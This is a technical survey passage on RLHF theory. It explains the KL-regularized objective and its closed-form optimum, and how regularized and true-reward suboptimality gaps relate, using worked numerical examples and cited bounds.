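# KL-regularized and true-reward guarantees in reinforcement learning from human feedback

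## What are the two ways of measuring how far a policy falls short?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It suits qualities that people recognize more easily than they can define, such as tone or helpfulness. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to give answers a numerical score. The language model is then trained to score highly, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

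In mathematical work on RLHF, researchers study how much data the procedure needs to produce a good model, and they define "good" in two ways. In some theorems, a model's score is its reward minus the KL penalty, and the trained model is compared with the model that scores highest. In others, the score is the reward alone. Two papers can therefore analyze the same algorithm and state similar-looking bounds on different quantities.

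### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF is one part of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between instruction tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. He illustrates the combined effect of these stages with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had no post-training, continues with George W. Bush and then produces fragments about gambling legislation and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which did, gives two sentences on Bush and stops.

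The standard pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning on good examples, which produces the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). A policy assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$, so every language model is a policy. Most of the theory treats a whole response as a single action that earns a single reward, a setup known as a contextual bandit.

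Next comes the human data. The reference policy generates two responses to a prompt and a labeler picks one. To get from picks to scores, the theory assumes that a hidden function $r^*(x,y)$, the true reward, governs the labelers' choices through the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

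Responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it 88%.

The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore changes no choice probability, and no number of comparisons can reveal that amount. Rafailov and colleagues show that this is harmless because the shift doesn't change the best policy under the penalized objective. The shift also cancels out of both gaps below.

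The simplest reward model is linear. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, write the reward as $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the prompt and response, and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ weights. The numbers in $\phi(x,y)$, called features, are usually what a pretrained model computes just before its last layer. They hold the features fixed to keep the analysis simple, although real reward-model training adjusts them too. They also require the weights to sum to zero, which removes one direction that comparisons may leave undetermined.

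Maximum likelihood then picks the weights under which the labelers' recorded choices are most probable. If $y_i^+$ is the response that the labeler preferred in comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ the other one, the estimate $\hat\theta$ maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\big(\phi(x_i,y_i^+)-\phi(x_i,y_i^-)\big)\Big),$$

and the estimated reward is $\hat r=r_{\hat\theta}$. With $n$ comparisons the error in the weights shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, but Zhu and colleagues measure that error in a norm that weights each direction by how much the compared responses differed along it. If no pair in the data ever differed in some feature, the bound gives no information about the weight on that feature.

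In the last phase the language model trains to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The KL coefficient $\beta>0$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues write that this penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and keeps the policy's answers varied. In practice, developers subtract $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward of each sampled response and maximize the result with a general-purpose algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO).

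### KL divergence and the regularized optimum

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Draw a response from $\pi$, take the ratio of the probabilities that $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ give it, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of that number over prompts and responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

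The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. Swapping $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ generally changes its value. If $\pi$ always gives the same response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives that response with probability $p$, the divergence is $\log(1/p)$. This is about 2.3 for a response with a 10% chance under the reference policy, and about 13.8 for a one-in-a-million response. If $\pi$ ever gives a response that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ can never produce, the divergence is infinite, as Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*.

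The penalized objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt, drop $x$ from the notation, and let $r$ be any reward function. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$, repairs that, and the objective becomes

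$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{r,\beta})+\beta\log Z,\qquad \pi_{r,\beta}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for every policy. The KL term is zero at $\pi=\pi_{r,\beta}$ and lowers the objective for every other policy, so $\pi_{r,\beta}$ is the only maximizer and $\beta\log Z$ is the maximum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof in an appendix. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) derives the same result from a more general identity, again using only the fact that KL divergence cannot be negative. He finds the formula in 2000s control theory and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

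When $r$ is the true reward $r^*$, the solution is the regularized optimum, $\pi^*_\beta\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r^*/\beta}$. When $r$ is the estimate $\hat r$, the solution is the policy that a perfect optimizer would return from the data.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, solves the formula for the reward, giving $r=\beta\log(\pi_{r,\beta}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. The $Z$ term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and developers can fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO is based on the same penalized objective.

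A small example shows what $\beta$ does. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. Response A has true reward 1 and a 10% chance under the reference policy. Response B has true reward 0 and a 90% chance. The regularized optimum gives A with probability

- 10.9% at $\beta=10$,
- 23% at $\beta=1$,
- 45% at $\beta=0.5$,
- 99.96% at $\beta=0.1$.

As $\beta$ grows without limit, $\pi^*_\beta$ approaches the reference policy. As $\beta$ falls to zero, it concentrates on the highest-reward response that the reference policy can produce. If several responses tie, it divides probability among them in the same proportions as the reference policy. If no highest reward exists, $\pi^*_\beta$ does not converge as $\beta$ falls to zero. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates such a case. The starting distribution is a cluster of points in the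 plane and the reward rises steadily to the right, so the optimum can move right without bound as the penalty weakens.

### Three objectives that look alike

Combining the two reward functions with the penalty gives three objectives that matter here, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) defines all three.

| Objective | Formula | Policy that maximizes it | Computable from the data? |
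|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | $\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$ | Yes |
| Regularized objective, $J_\beta(\pi)$ | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | $\pi^*_\beta\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r^*/\beta}$ | No, $r^*$ is unknown |
| True expected reward, $J(\pi)$ | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]$ | Any policy that always gives a highest-reward response | No, $r^*$ is unknown |

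The training objective and the regularized objective are easy to confuse because their notation differs only by a hat. The theorems about regularized performance concern $J_\beta$, which uses the true reward, so they don't describe the score on a training dashboard.

In the two-response example with $\beta=0.5$, suppose the reward model has the responses backwards, with $\hat r=0$ for A and $\hat r=1$ for B. A perfect optimizer returns a policy that gives A only 1.5% of the time. Its training score is 0.95, the highest that any policy can reach, so its gap under the training objective is zero. Its value under $J_\beta$ is about $-0.02$, while the regularized optimum reaches 0.25. A theorem that bounds the regularized gap has to account for this loss of 0.26, so it must address how well the data determine the reward.

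### The two gaps

Let $\hat\pi$ be the learned policy, the one that an algorithm returns from the data. The regularized gap is

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\Vert\pi^*_\beta).$$

The equality follows from the derivation above. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only for $\pi^*_\beta$. Changing $\beta$ changes both the objective used to score a policy and the policy that maximizes it, so a regularized gap of 0.01 at $\beta=1$ and one of 0.01 at $\beta=0.1$ are measured against different optimal policies.

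The true-reward gap is

$$J(\pi^{c})-J(\hat\pi),$$

where $\pi^{c}$ is the comparator, the policy against which the learned one is up for judgment. The definition is incomplete until someone names it. Against the best possible policy the gap cannot be negative. Against a weaker comparator it can be, which simply means that the learned policy earns more.

Return to the example at $\beta=0.5$ with two candidate policies. One always gives response A. Its true reward is 1, so its true-reward gap to the best policy is zero, but its divergence from the reference policy costs $0.5\times2.30=1.15$ and leaves it with a regularized gap of 0.40. The other candidate is the regularized optimum. Its regularized gap is zero, yet it gives A only 45% of the time, so it falls 0.55 short of the best policy in true reward. The two measures rank the candidates in opposite orders. And the 0.55 depends on the comparator: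 measured against the reference policy, which earns 0.10, the same candidate has a gap of $-0.35$. (The next section works out how large such disagreements can get in general.)

Researchers differ in which gap they bound and which comparator they choose. Zhu and colleagues leave out the KL term. Their learned policy always gives the response with the highest estimated reward, and they compare it with the policy that always gives the response with the highest true reward. Huang and colleagues also measure only true reward, but they allow "any comparator policy of interest", and the amount of data their guarantee requires depends on how well the data cover that comparator. They measure coverage with a coefficient, the average of $\pi^c(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the comparator's responses. For the policy that always gives A, the coefficient is 10. The more often a comparator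 gives responses that are rare in the data, the more comparisons the learned policy needs to compete with it.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, bound the regularized gap, with $\pi^*_\beta$ as the comparator. Ji and colleagues do the same for a learner that acts repeatedly, and they sum its gaps over all rounds to get its regret. They warn that an algorithm with very low regularized regret may still have higher ordinary regret than the best attainable, especially when the penalty is strong. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, apply the regularized gap to writing assistants whose users correct the drafts. Their $J$ measures the expected amount of editing, so lower values are better and the penalty is added rather than subtracted.

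*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) defines both gaps using the true reward. It then compares RLHF with DPO by the true-reward gap between each algorithm's policy and the best policy. Because both algorithms aim at the regularized optimum instead, their bounds include an extra term for the mismatch.

The regularized gap also applies beyond single responses. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) studies a learner that takes many steps and incurs the KL penalty at each one. The regularized gap is still $\beta$ times a KL divergence, now between whole sequences of states and actions. But the error comes from a different source, because the learner knows the rewards and has to estimate how its actions change the state. The results therefore apply to the KL penalty in RLHF but not to learning from human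 comparisons.

### Shared assumptions and notation

Most of the RLHF theorems rest on the same three assumptions about the true reward.

First, there is a fixed function $r^*$ that, together with the Bradley–Terry formula, accounts for all the labelers' choices. The reward is "true" only in this sense. If labelers reliably prefer flattering answers, then $r^*$ gives flattery a high value, and a policy with a small true-reward gap is one that flatters well.

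Second, $r^*$ is bounded. Xiong and colleagues and Nika and colleagues assume values between 0 and 1, while Huang and colleagues allow any range from 0 to some $R_{\max}\ge 1$. Under Bradley–Terry, the range limits how often labelers can prefer one response to another. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best response beats the worst at most 73% of the time, so a pair on which labelers agree 95% of the time needs a range of at least about 2.9.

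Third, $r^*$ belongs to the class of functions that the learner fits, a condition called realizability. For a linear class, this means that some weights $\theta$ reproduce $r^*$ exactly. With a language model's fixed features, such weights may not exist, and a later section covers what happens when they don't.

Many of the papers simplify the computational problem. Xiong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues assume an oracle that returns the exact maximizer of the penalized objective for any given reward function. Their gaps therefore reflect only limited data, and their theorems leave out the additional loss when a training run stops early or gets stuck. Nika and colleagues analyze both exact and approximate optimization.

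The papers use symbols differently, and the conflict over $\eta$ matters most. Xiong and colleagues write $\eta$ for the weight on the KL penalty, which is $\beta$ here, and use $\beta$ for the weight on an uncertainty penalty. Zhao and colleagues and Ji and colleagues put $1/\eta$ in front of the KL term, so for them a small $\eta$ means a strong penalty. In the two-response example, setting $\eta=0.1$ produces response A 99.96% of the time under the first convention and 10.9% under the second. Xiong and colleagues and Ji and colleagues also include the KL penalty in $J$. From here on, this report states every paper's results with $\beta$ as the weight on the KL term and $J$ as true expected reward alone.

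| Work | Its symbol for the KL weight $\beta$ | Objective in its gap | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | none | $J$ | Best possible policy |
| Huang and colleagues | $\beta$ | $J$ | Any policy, at a price set by coverage |
| Nika and colleagues | $\beta$ | $J$ and $J_\beta$ | Best possible policy for $J$, $\pi^*_\beta$ for $J_\beta$ |
| Xiong and colleagues | $\eta$ | $J_\beta$ | Any policy in the class for a fixed dataset, $\pi^*_\beta$ online |
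| Zhao and colleagues | $1/\eta$ | $J_\beta$ | $\pi^*_\beta$ |
| Ji and colleagues | $1/\eta$ | $J_\beta$, summed over rounds | $\pi^*_\beta$ |
| Misra and colleagues | $\beta$ | $J_\beta$, written as a cost | $\pi^*_\beta$ |
| Liu | $\beta$ | $J_\beta$ over many steps | Regularized optimum over many steps |

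## How does one gap convert into the other?

Both gaps use the true reward and differ only in their KL terms, so an identity connects them. It holds for any data, any learning algorithm and any reward function. It doesn't always give a useful bound, because the KL terms can be larger than the range of the reward.

### The exact identity

By definition, $J(\pi)=J_\beta(\pi)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for every policy at a finite divergence from the reference policy. Write this once for the comparator $\pi^c$ and once for the learned policy $\hat\pi$, then subtract:

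$$J(\pi^c)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J_\beta(\pi^c)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\big]+\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^c\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

The first bracket compares the two policies under the regularized objective, and the second compares how far each has moved from the reference policy. The true-reward gap is larger than the first bracket if the comparator has moved farther, and smaller if the learned policy has. Two policies at the same divergence differ by the same amount under $J$ and $J_\beta$, so both objectives rank them the same way.

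The first bracket equals the regularized gap only when the comparator is $\pi^*_\beta$. Every other comparator scores lower than $\pi^*_\beta$ under $J_\beta$, which gives an inequality:

$$J(\pi^c)-J(\hat\pi)\le\underbrace{J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)}_{\text{regularized gap}}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^c\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

A version of the earlier two-response prompt with a rarer good response shows the sizes involved. Response A has reward 1 and a 1% chance under the reference policy, while response B has reward 0 and a 99% chance. The comparator always gives A, and the learned policy is the same as the reference policy, as if training had changed nothing.

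At $\beta=0.5$ the comparator, which is always right, has a penalty of $0.5\times\log 100=2.303$ and a regularized value of $-1.303$. The reference policy, which is the untrained model, has no penalty and a value of 0.010. The first bracket is therefore $-1.313$, so the reference policy scores higher than the comparator under the regularized objective. Adding the second term, $2.303$, gives the reference policy's true-reward gap, which is 0.99 in the comparator's favor.

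### The regularized gap is a KL divergence

Recall that every policy's regularized value falls short of the maximum, $\beta\log Z$, by $\beta$ times its divergence from the regularized optimum:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^*_\beta).$$

For a learner that takes many steps, Liu applies the one-step identity at every state along the path. The optimal values of successive states cancel in the sum, leaving $\beta$ times the expected total of the per-step divergences.

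*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) states the identity for an arbitrary reward function, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) writes it out for sequences of tokens. The second paper concludes that reward minus KL penalty is a sensible metric for comparing training methods, because it equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the optimal policy and can be calculated without computing $Z$. But the metric measures distance to the optimum for whichever reward the developer uses.

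Adding the KL penalty back to $J_\beta(\pi)$ gives the true reward of any policy in terms of two divergences:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z+\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^*_\beta)\big].$$

A policy earns more true reward the farther it is from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the closer it is to the regularized optimum $\pi^*_\beta$. The regularized gap measures only the divergence from $\pi^*_\beta$. A small gap is therefore enough to guarantee high true reward when $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi^*_\beta$ are far apart, but when they are close, a policy can be near $\pi^*_\beta$ without having moved far from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

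In the example at $\beta=0.5$, $\pi^*_\beta$ and the reference policy have close regularized values. The normalizing sum is $Z=0.99+0.01\,e^{2}=1.064$, so $\pi^*_\beta$ gives response A only 6.9% of the time and its regularized value is $0.5\log 1.064=0.031$. The reference policy's value is 0.010, so its regularized gap is 0.021, while its true-reward gap is 0.99.

### What a small gap of one kind implies about the other

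A small regularized gap does guarantee something about true reward if the comparator is $\pi^*_\beta$. Misra and colleagues define this mixed measure, which they call unregularized sub-optimality, for settings where a developer wants to compete with the regularized optimum but cares only about the plain cost. They bound it through the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' probabilities. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, two policies whose total variation distance is $t$ differ in true reward by at most $Rt$. (Misra and colleagues prove this with an extra factor of 2.)

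Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, supplies the link to the regularized gap: total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Write $g$ for the regularized gap. The divergence is then $g/\beta$, and

$$J(\pi^*_\beta)-J(\hat\pi)\le R\sqrt{\frac{g}{2\beta}}.$$

For the untrained model at $\beta=0.5$, the bound is 0.145 and the actual shortfall from $\pi^*_\beta$ is 0.059. The square root makes the bound large relative to $g$ when $g$ is small, which increases the amount of data the true-reward guarantee needs. A bound on the shortfall from any other comparator must also include the regularization bias.

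The reverse implication fails. Misra and colleagues point out that two policies can be within $\epsilon$ in total variation while the KL penalty on one of them is infinite. Suppose a policy copies $\pi^*_\beta$ except that, with probability $\epsilon$, it gives a response that the reference policy never gives. Its true reward differs from that of $\pi^*_\beta$ by at most $R\epsilon$, but its regularized gap is infinite. They rule this out by assuming that $\beta\,|\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})|$ is at most some $V_{\max}$ for every policy in the class and every response. Under that assumption, a policy within total variation distance $\epsilon$ of $\pi^*_\beta$ has a regularized gap of at most $2\epsilon(R+V_{\max})$.

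### The discrepancy term D(π)

Nika and colleagues handle the conversion by naming the difference. Let $\pi^{\mathrm{best}}$ be a policy with the highest possible true reward. Their discrepancy $D(\pi)$ is the true-reward gap of $\pi$ against $\pi^{\mathrm{best}}$ minus its regularized gap. Substituting the definitions gives

$$D(\pi)=\big[J(\pi^{\mathrm{best}})-J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

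The bracket is the same for every policy, so $D$ falls by exactly $\beta$ for each unit of divergence from the reference policy.

Their Lemma 4.2 bounds $D$ from both sides:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\le\;D(\pi)\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\mathrm{best}}\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

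They state it for log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in a list of features up to normalization, and they assume that $\pi^*_\beta$ is one. The lower bound holds because $\pi^{\mathrm{best}}$ earns at least as much true reward as $\pi^*_\beta$. The upper bound holds because $\pi^*_\beta$ scores at least as high as $\pi^{\mathrm{best}}$ under the regularized objective.

The discrepancy can have either sign. At $\beta=0.5$ in the example, the reference policy has a true-reward gap of 0.99 and a regularized gap of 0.02, so its discrepancy is $0.99-0.02=0.97$. The lemma only bounds it between 0.04 and 2.30. The policy that always gives A has a true-reward gap of zero and a regularized gap of 1.33, so its discrepancy is $-1.33$.

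Nika and colleagues include $D$ in their theorems about both RLHF and DPO, and summarize it as a term of order $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\mathrm{best}}\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. They concede that this divergence may be unbounded, but argue that it won't be too large if the best policy, the regularized optimum and the reference policy are close to one another. More data does not remove the term. For DPO, they show that $D$ is at most $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\mathrm{best}}\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a remainder that shrinks as $n^{-3/2}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

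When they compare the two algorithms, though, they set $D$ aside, and part of their argument assumes that it is similar for both. The assumption is easy to check with the formula above, because the two discrepancies differ by $\beta$ times the difference in the learned policies' divergences from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If the divergence is larger by 2 for DPO's policy and $\beta=0.1$, the discrepancies differ by 0.2, which is a fifth of the range when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The comparison is therefore sound when the two policies have similar divergences, and needs a correction otherwise.

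### The regularization bias and its simplest bound

Now suppose that learning is perfect and $\hat\pi=\pi^*_\beta$. The regularized gap is zero, and the true-reward gap that remains is the regularization bias. The identity gives it exactly:

$$J(\pi^c)-J(\pi^*_\beta)=\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^c\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^c\Vert\pi^*_\beta)\big].$$

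Dropping the two negative terms leaves the usual bound, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^c\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove it in one line:

$$J(\pi^c)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^c\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=J_\beta(\pi^c)\le J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)\le J(\pi^*_\beta).$$

They treat the conversion as well known and remark that the argument requires only a nonnegative penalty, so it holds for any reward and for penalties other than KL. They also prove a tighter version that keeps the term $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

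If the comparator always gives a single best response, the bound is $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{best}))$, which can be very large for long responses. For example, if the best response has 100 tokens and the reference policy chooses each with probability 1/2, the response has probability $2^{-100}$ and $\log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{best}))$ is about 69. The bound is then below 1 only if $\beta$ is below about 0.014.

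Most prompts have many good answers. Müller and Cayci show that the smallest divergence from the reference policy to any policy confined to a set of responses is $-\log$ of the set's total probability under the reference policy. If 1% of the reference policy's samples are as good as the best possible answer, the bias is at most $\beta\log 100$. For a given $\beta$, this bound depends only on how often the reference policy produces a top answer, however improbable each individual answer is.

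The table follows the example from a strong penalty to a weak one. The comparator always gives response A.

| $\beta$ | True reward of $\pi^*_\beta$ | Bias | Simple bound, $\beta\log 100$ | Tighter bound | Regularized gap of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.973 | 4.61 | 4.60 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.931 | 2.30 | 2.26 | 0.021 |
| 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.171 |
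| 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.0045 | 0.46 | 0.0049 | 0.530 |
| 0.05 | 0.9999998 | 0.0000002 | 0.23 | 0.0000002 | 0.760 |

At $\beta=0.5$ the simple bound is useless, since no policy can lose more than 1. At $\beta=0.1$ it is about a hundred times too large. The tighter bound is almost exact there, because $\pi^*_\beta$ is nearly as far from the reference policy as the comparator is. However, it can't be used to predict the bias in advance, because it requires knowing how far $\pi^*_\beta$ has moved.

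### Why the bias can shrink exponentially

The simple bound is proportional to $\beta$, so it halves between $\beta=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$. The bias in the table falls much more over the same range because there is a clear margin between the two rewards.

Let $p$ be the reference policy's total probability on the best responses to a prompt, and suppose that every other response is worse by at least a margin $\Delta$. In the formula for $\pi^*_\beta$, the best responses have total weight $p\,e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$, and all the others together have at most $(1-p)\,e^{(r_{\max}-\Delta)/\beta}$. Dividing the second by the first limits the probability that $\pi^*_\beta$ gives a response outside the best set. With rewards between 0 and $R$,

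$$\text{bias}\le R\,\frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}.$$

For the example at $\beta=0.1$, this is $99\,e^{-10}=0.0045$, which matches the true value to two digits. At $\beta=0.5$ it is 13.4, which gives no information. The exponential outweighs the factor in front of it only when $\beta$ is below roughly $\Delta/\log(1/p)$, so the rarer the good response is, the weaker the penalty must be before $\pi^*_\beta$ gives it often. In the example, $\pi^*_\beta$ gives A half the time at $\beta=1/\log 99\approx0.22$.

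Weed (2018), in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, found the same two regimes in a more general problem. Adding an entropy term to a linear optimization problem makes it faster to solve, and Weed bounds how much the term distorts the answer. When the unknown is a probability distribution over $d$ options, adding this term is KL regularization with a uniform reference policy. In that case, the loss is at most $\Delta\,e\,d\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}$ for $\beta\le\Delta/(1+\log d)$. For larger $\beta$, only a bound of $\beta\log d$ is available.

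Weed shows that both regimes occur when there is one good option and $d-1$ equally bad ones. If $\beta\ge\Delta/\log(\varepsilon d)$, the penalized solution achieves at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the possible improvement over a bad option. Below the theorem's threshold, the exponential bound is correct to within a factor of nine. Setting $d=100$ gives another form of the example above, with a hundred equally likely responses, one of them good. The threshold is then 0.18, and at $\beta=0.1$ Weed's results put the bias between 0.0014 and 0.0123.

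Müller and Cayci extend the exponential rate to decisions over many steps, where earlier estimates shrank only in proportion to $\beta$. They prove upper and lower bounds that both scale as $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$, up to factors polynomial in $1/\beta$. Here $\Delta$ is the smallest shortfall of any suboptimal action in any state, so the rate depends on the state where a suboptimal action comes closest to optimal.

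That is a reason for caution with language models. Changing one word of an excellent answer usually gives another that is almost as good, so the margin below the best response may be tiny. Weed calls the margin "quite brittle" for this reason and suggests counting everything within $\tau$ of the best as good enough, accepting a loss of $\tau$, and using the margin below that group. This works if the rewards fall into clusters with space between them.

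The slow rate returns when there is no space between the best reward and the others. Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The bias against the best possible reward is $\beta-1/(e^{1/\beta}-1)$, which is almost exactly $\beta$ when the penalty is weak. At $\beta=0.1$ it is 0.10, about 22 times the bias in the two-response example, even though this reference policy gives a response worth more than 0.9 a tenth of the time. Halving $\beta$ only halves the bias. Whether a real reward function behaves more like the two-response example or the even spread is an empirical question, and the answer can differ from prompt to prompt.

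### A small regularized gap with no data

The last column of the table moves in the opposite direction from the bias. As the penalty grows stronger, the regularized optimum gets worse in true reward, while the reference policy gets closer to optimal under the regularized objective. At $\beta=1$ the reference policy is within 0.007 of optimal under that objective, yet it gives the bad response 99% of the time.

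This happens in every problem with bounded rewards. Liu's Proposition 1 states that the reference policy's regularized gap is at most $H^3/(8\beta)$, where $H$ is the effective number of steps and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The proof starts from the KL form of the gap. For a single response,

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\Vert\pi^*_\beta)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[e^{(r^*(y)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}))/\beta}\Big]\le\frac{R^2}{8\beta}.$$

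The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds the expected exponential of a bounded random variable with mean zero. With $H$ steps, the total future reward can range over $H$ instead of $R$, and the per-step gaps add up, which produces $H^3$.

Liu needs the proposition to identify when a lower bound on sample size can hold. If the target gap is $H^3/(8\beta)$ or more, an algorithm can meet it by returning the reference policy without looking at any data, so no theorem can show that data are necessary. With single responses and rewards between 0 and 1, the reference policy meets a target of 0.01 whenever $\beta\ge12.5$. In the example, it already meets this target at $\beta=0.8$.

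A small regularized gap can therefore mean that the objective required very little, so the reference policy's own gap is a useful baseline. Suppose a learned policy in the two-response example has a regularized gap of 0.01. At $\beta=0.1$, where the reference policy's gap is 0.53, the KL form of the gap implies that the learned policy gives the good response at least 94% of the time. At $\beta=0.5$, where the reference policy's gap is 0.021, it implies that the learned policy gives the good response less than 13% of the time.

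## Do the fast learning rates hold for the true reward?

Theorems about learning from human comparisons usually give the amount of data an algorithm needs to bring its gap below a target $\varepsilon$. This amount grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ at the slow rate and $1/\varepsilon$ at the fast rate. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore requires four times as much data at the slow rate, but only twice as much at the fast rate.

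With $\beta$ fixed, the regularized gap shrinks at the fast rate. The true-reward gap does not shrink at that rate in the worst case, but it can when the best responses beat all the others by a clear margin. The sample counts below omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful only for comparing requirements.

### How the fast rate arises

Early analyses of RLHF with a KL penalty, including that of Xiong and colleagues, needed $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, the same as analyses without a penalty. Zhao and colleagues trace this to one step in the proofs. The learned policy maximizes the training objective, so the KL terms can be dropped, which leaves

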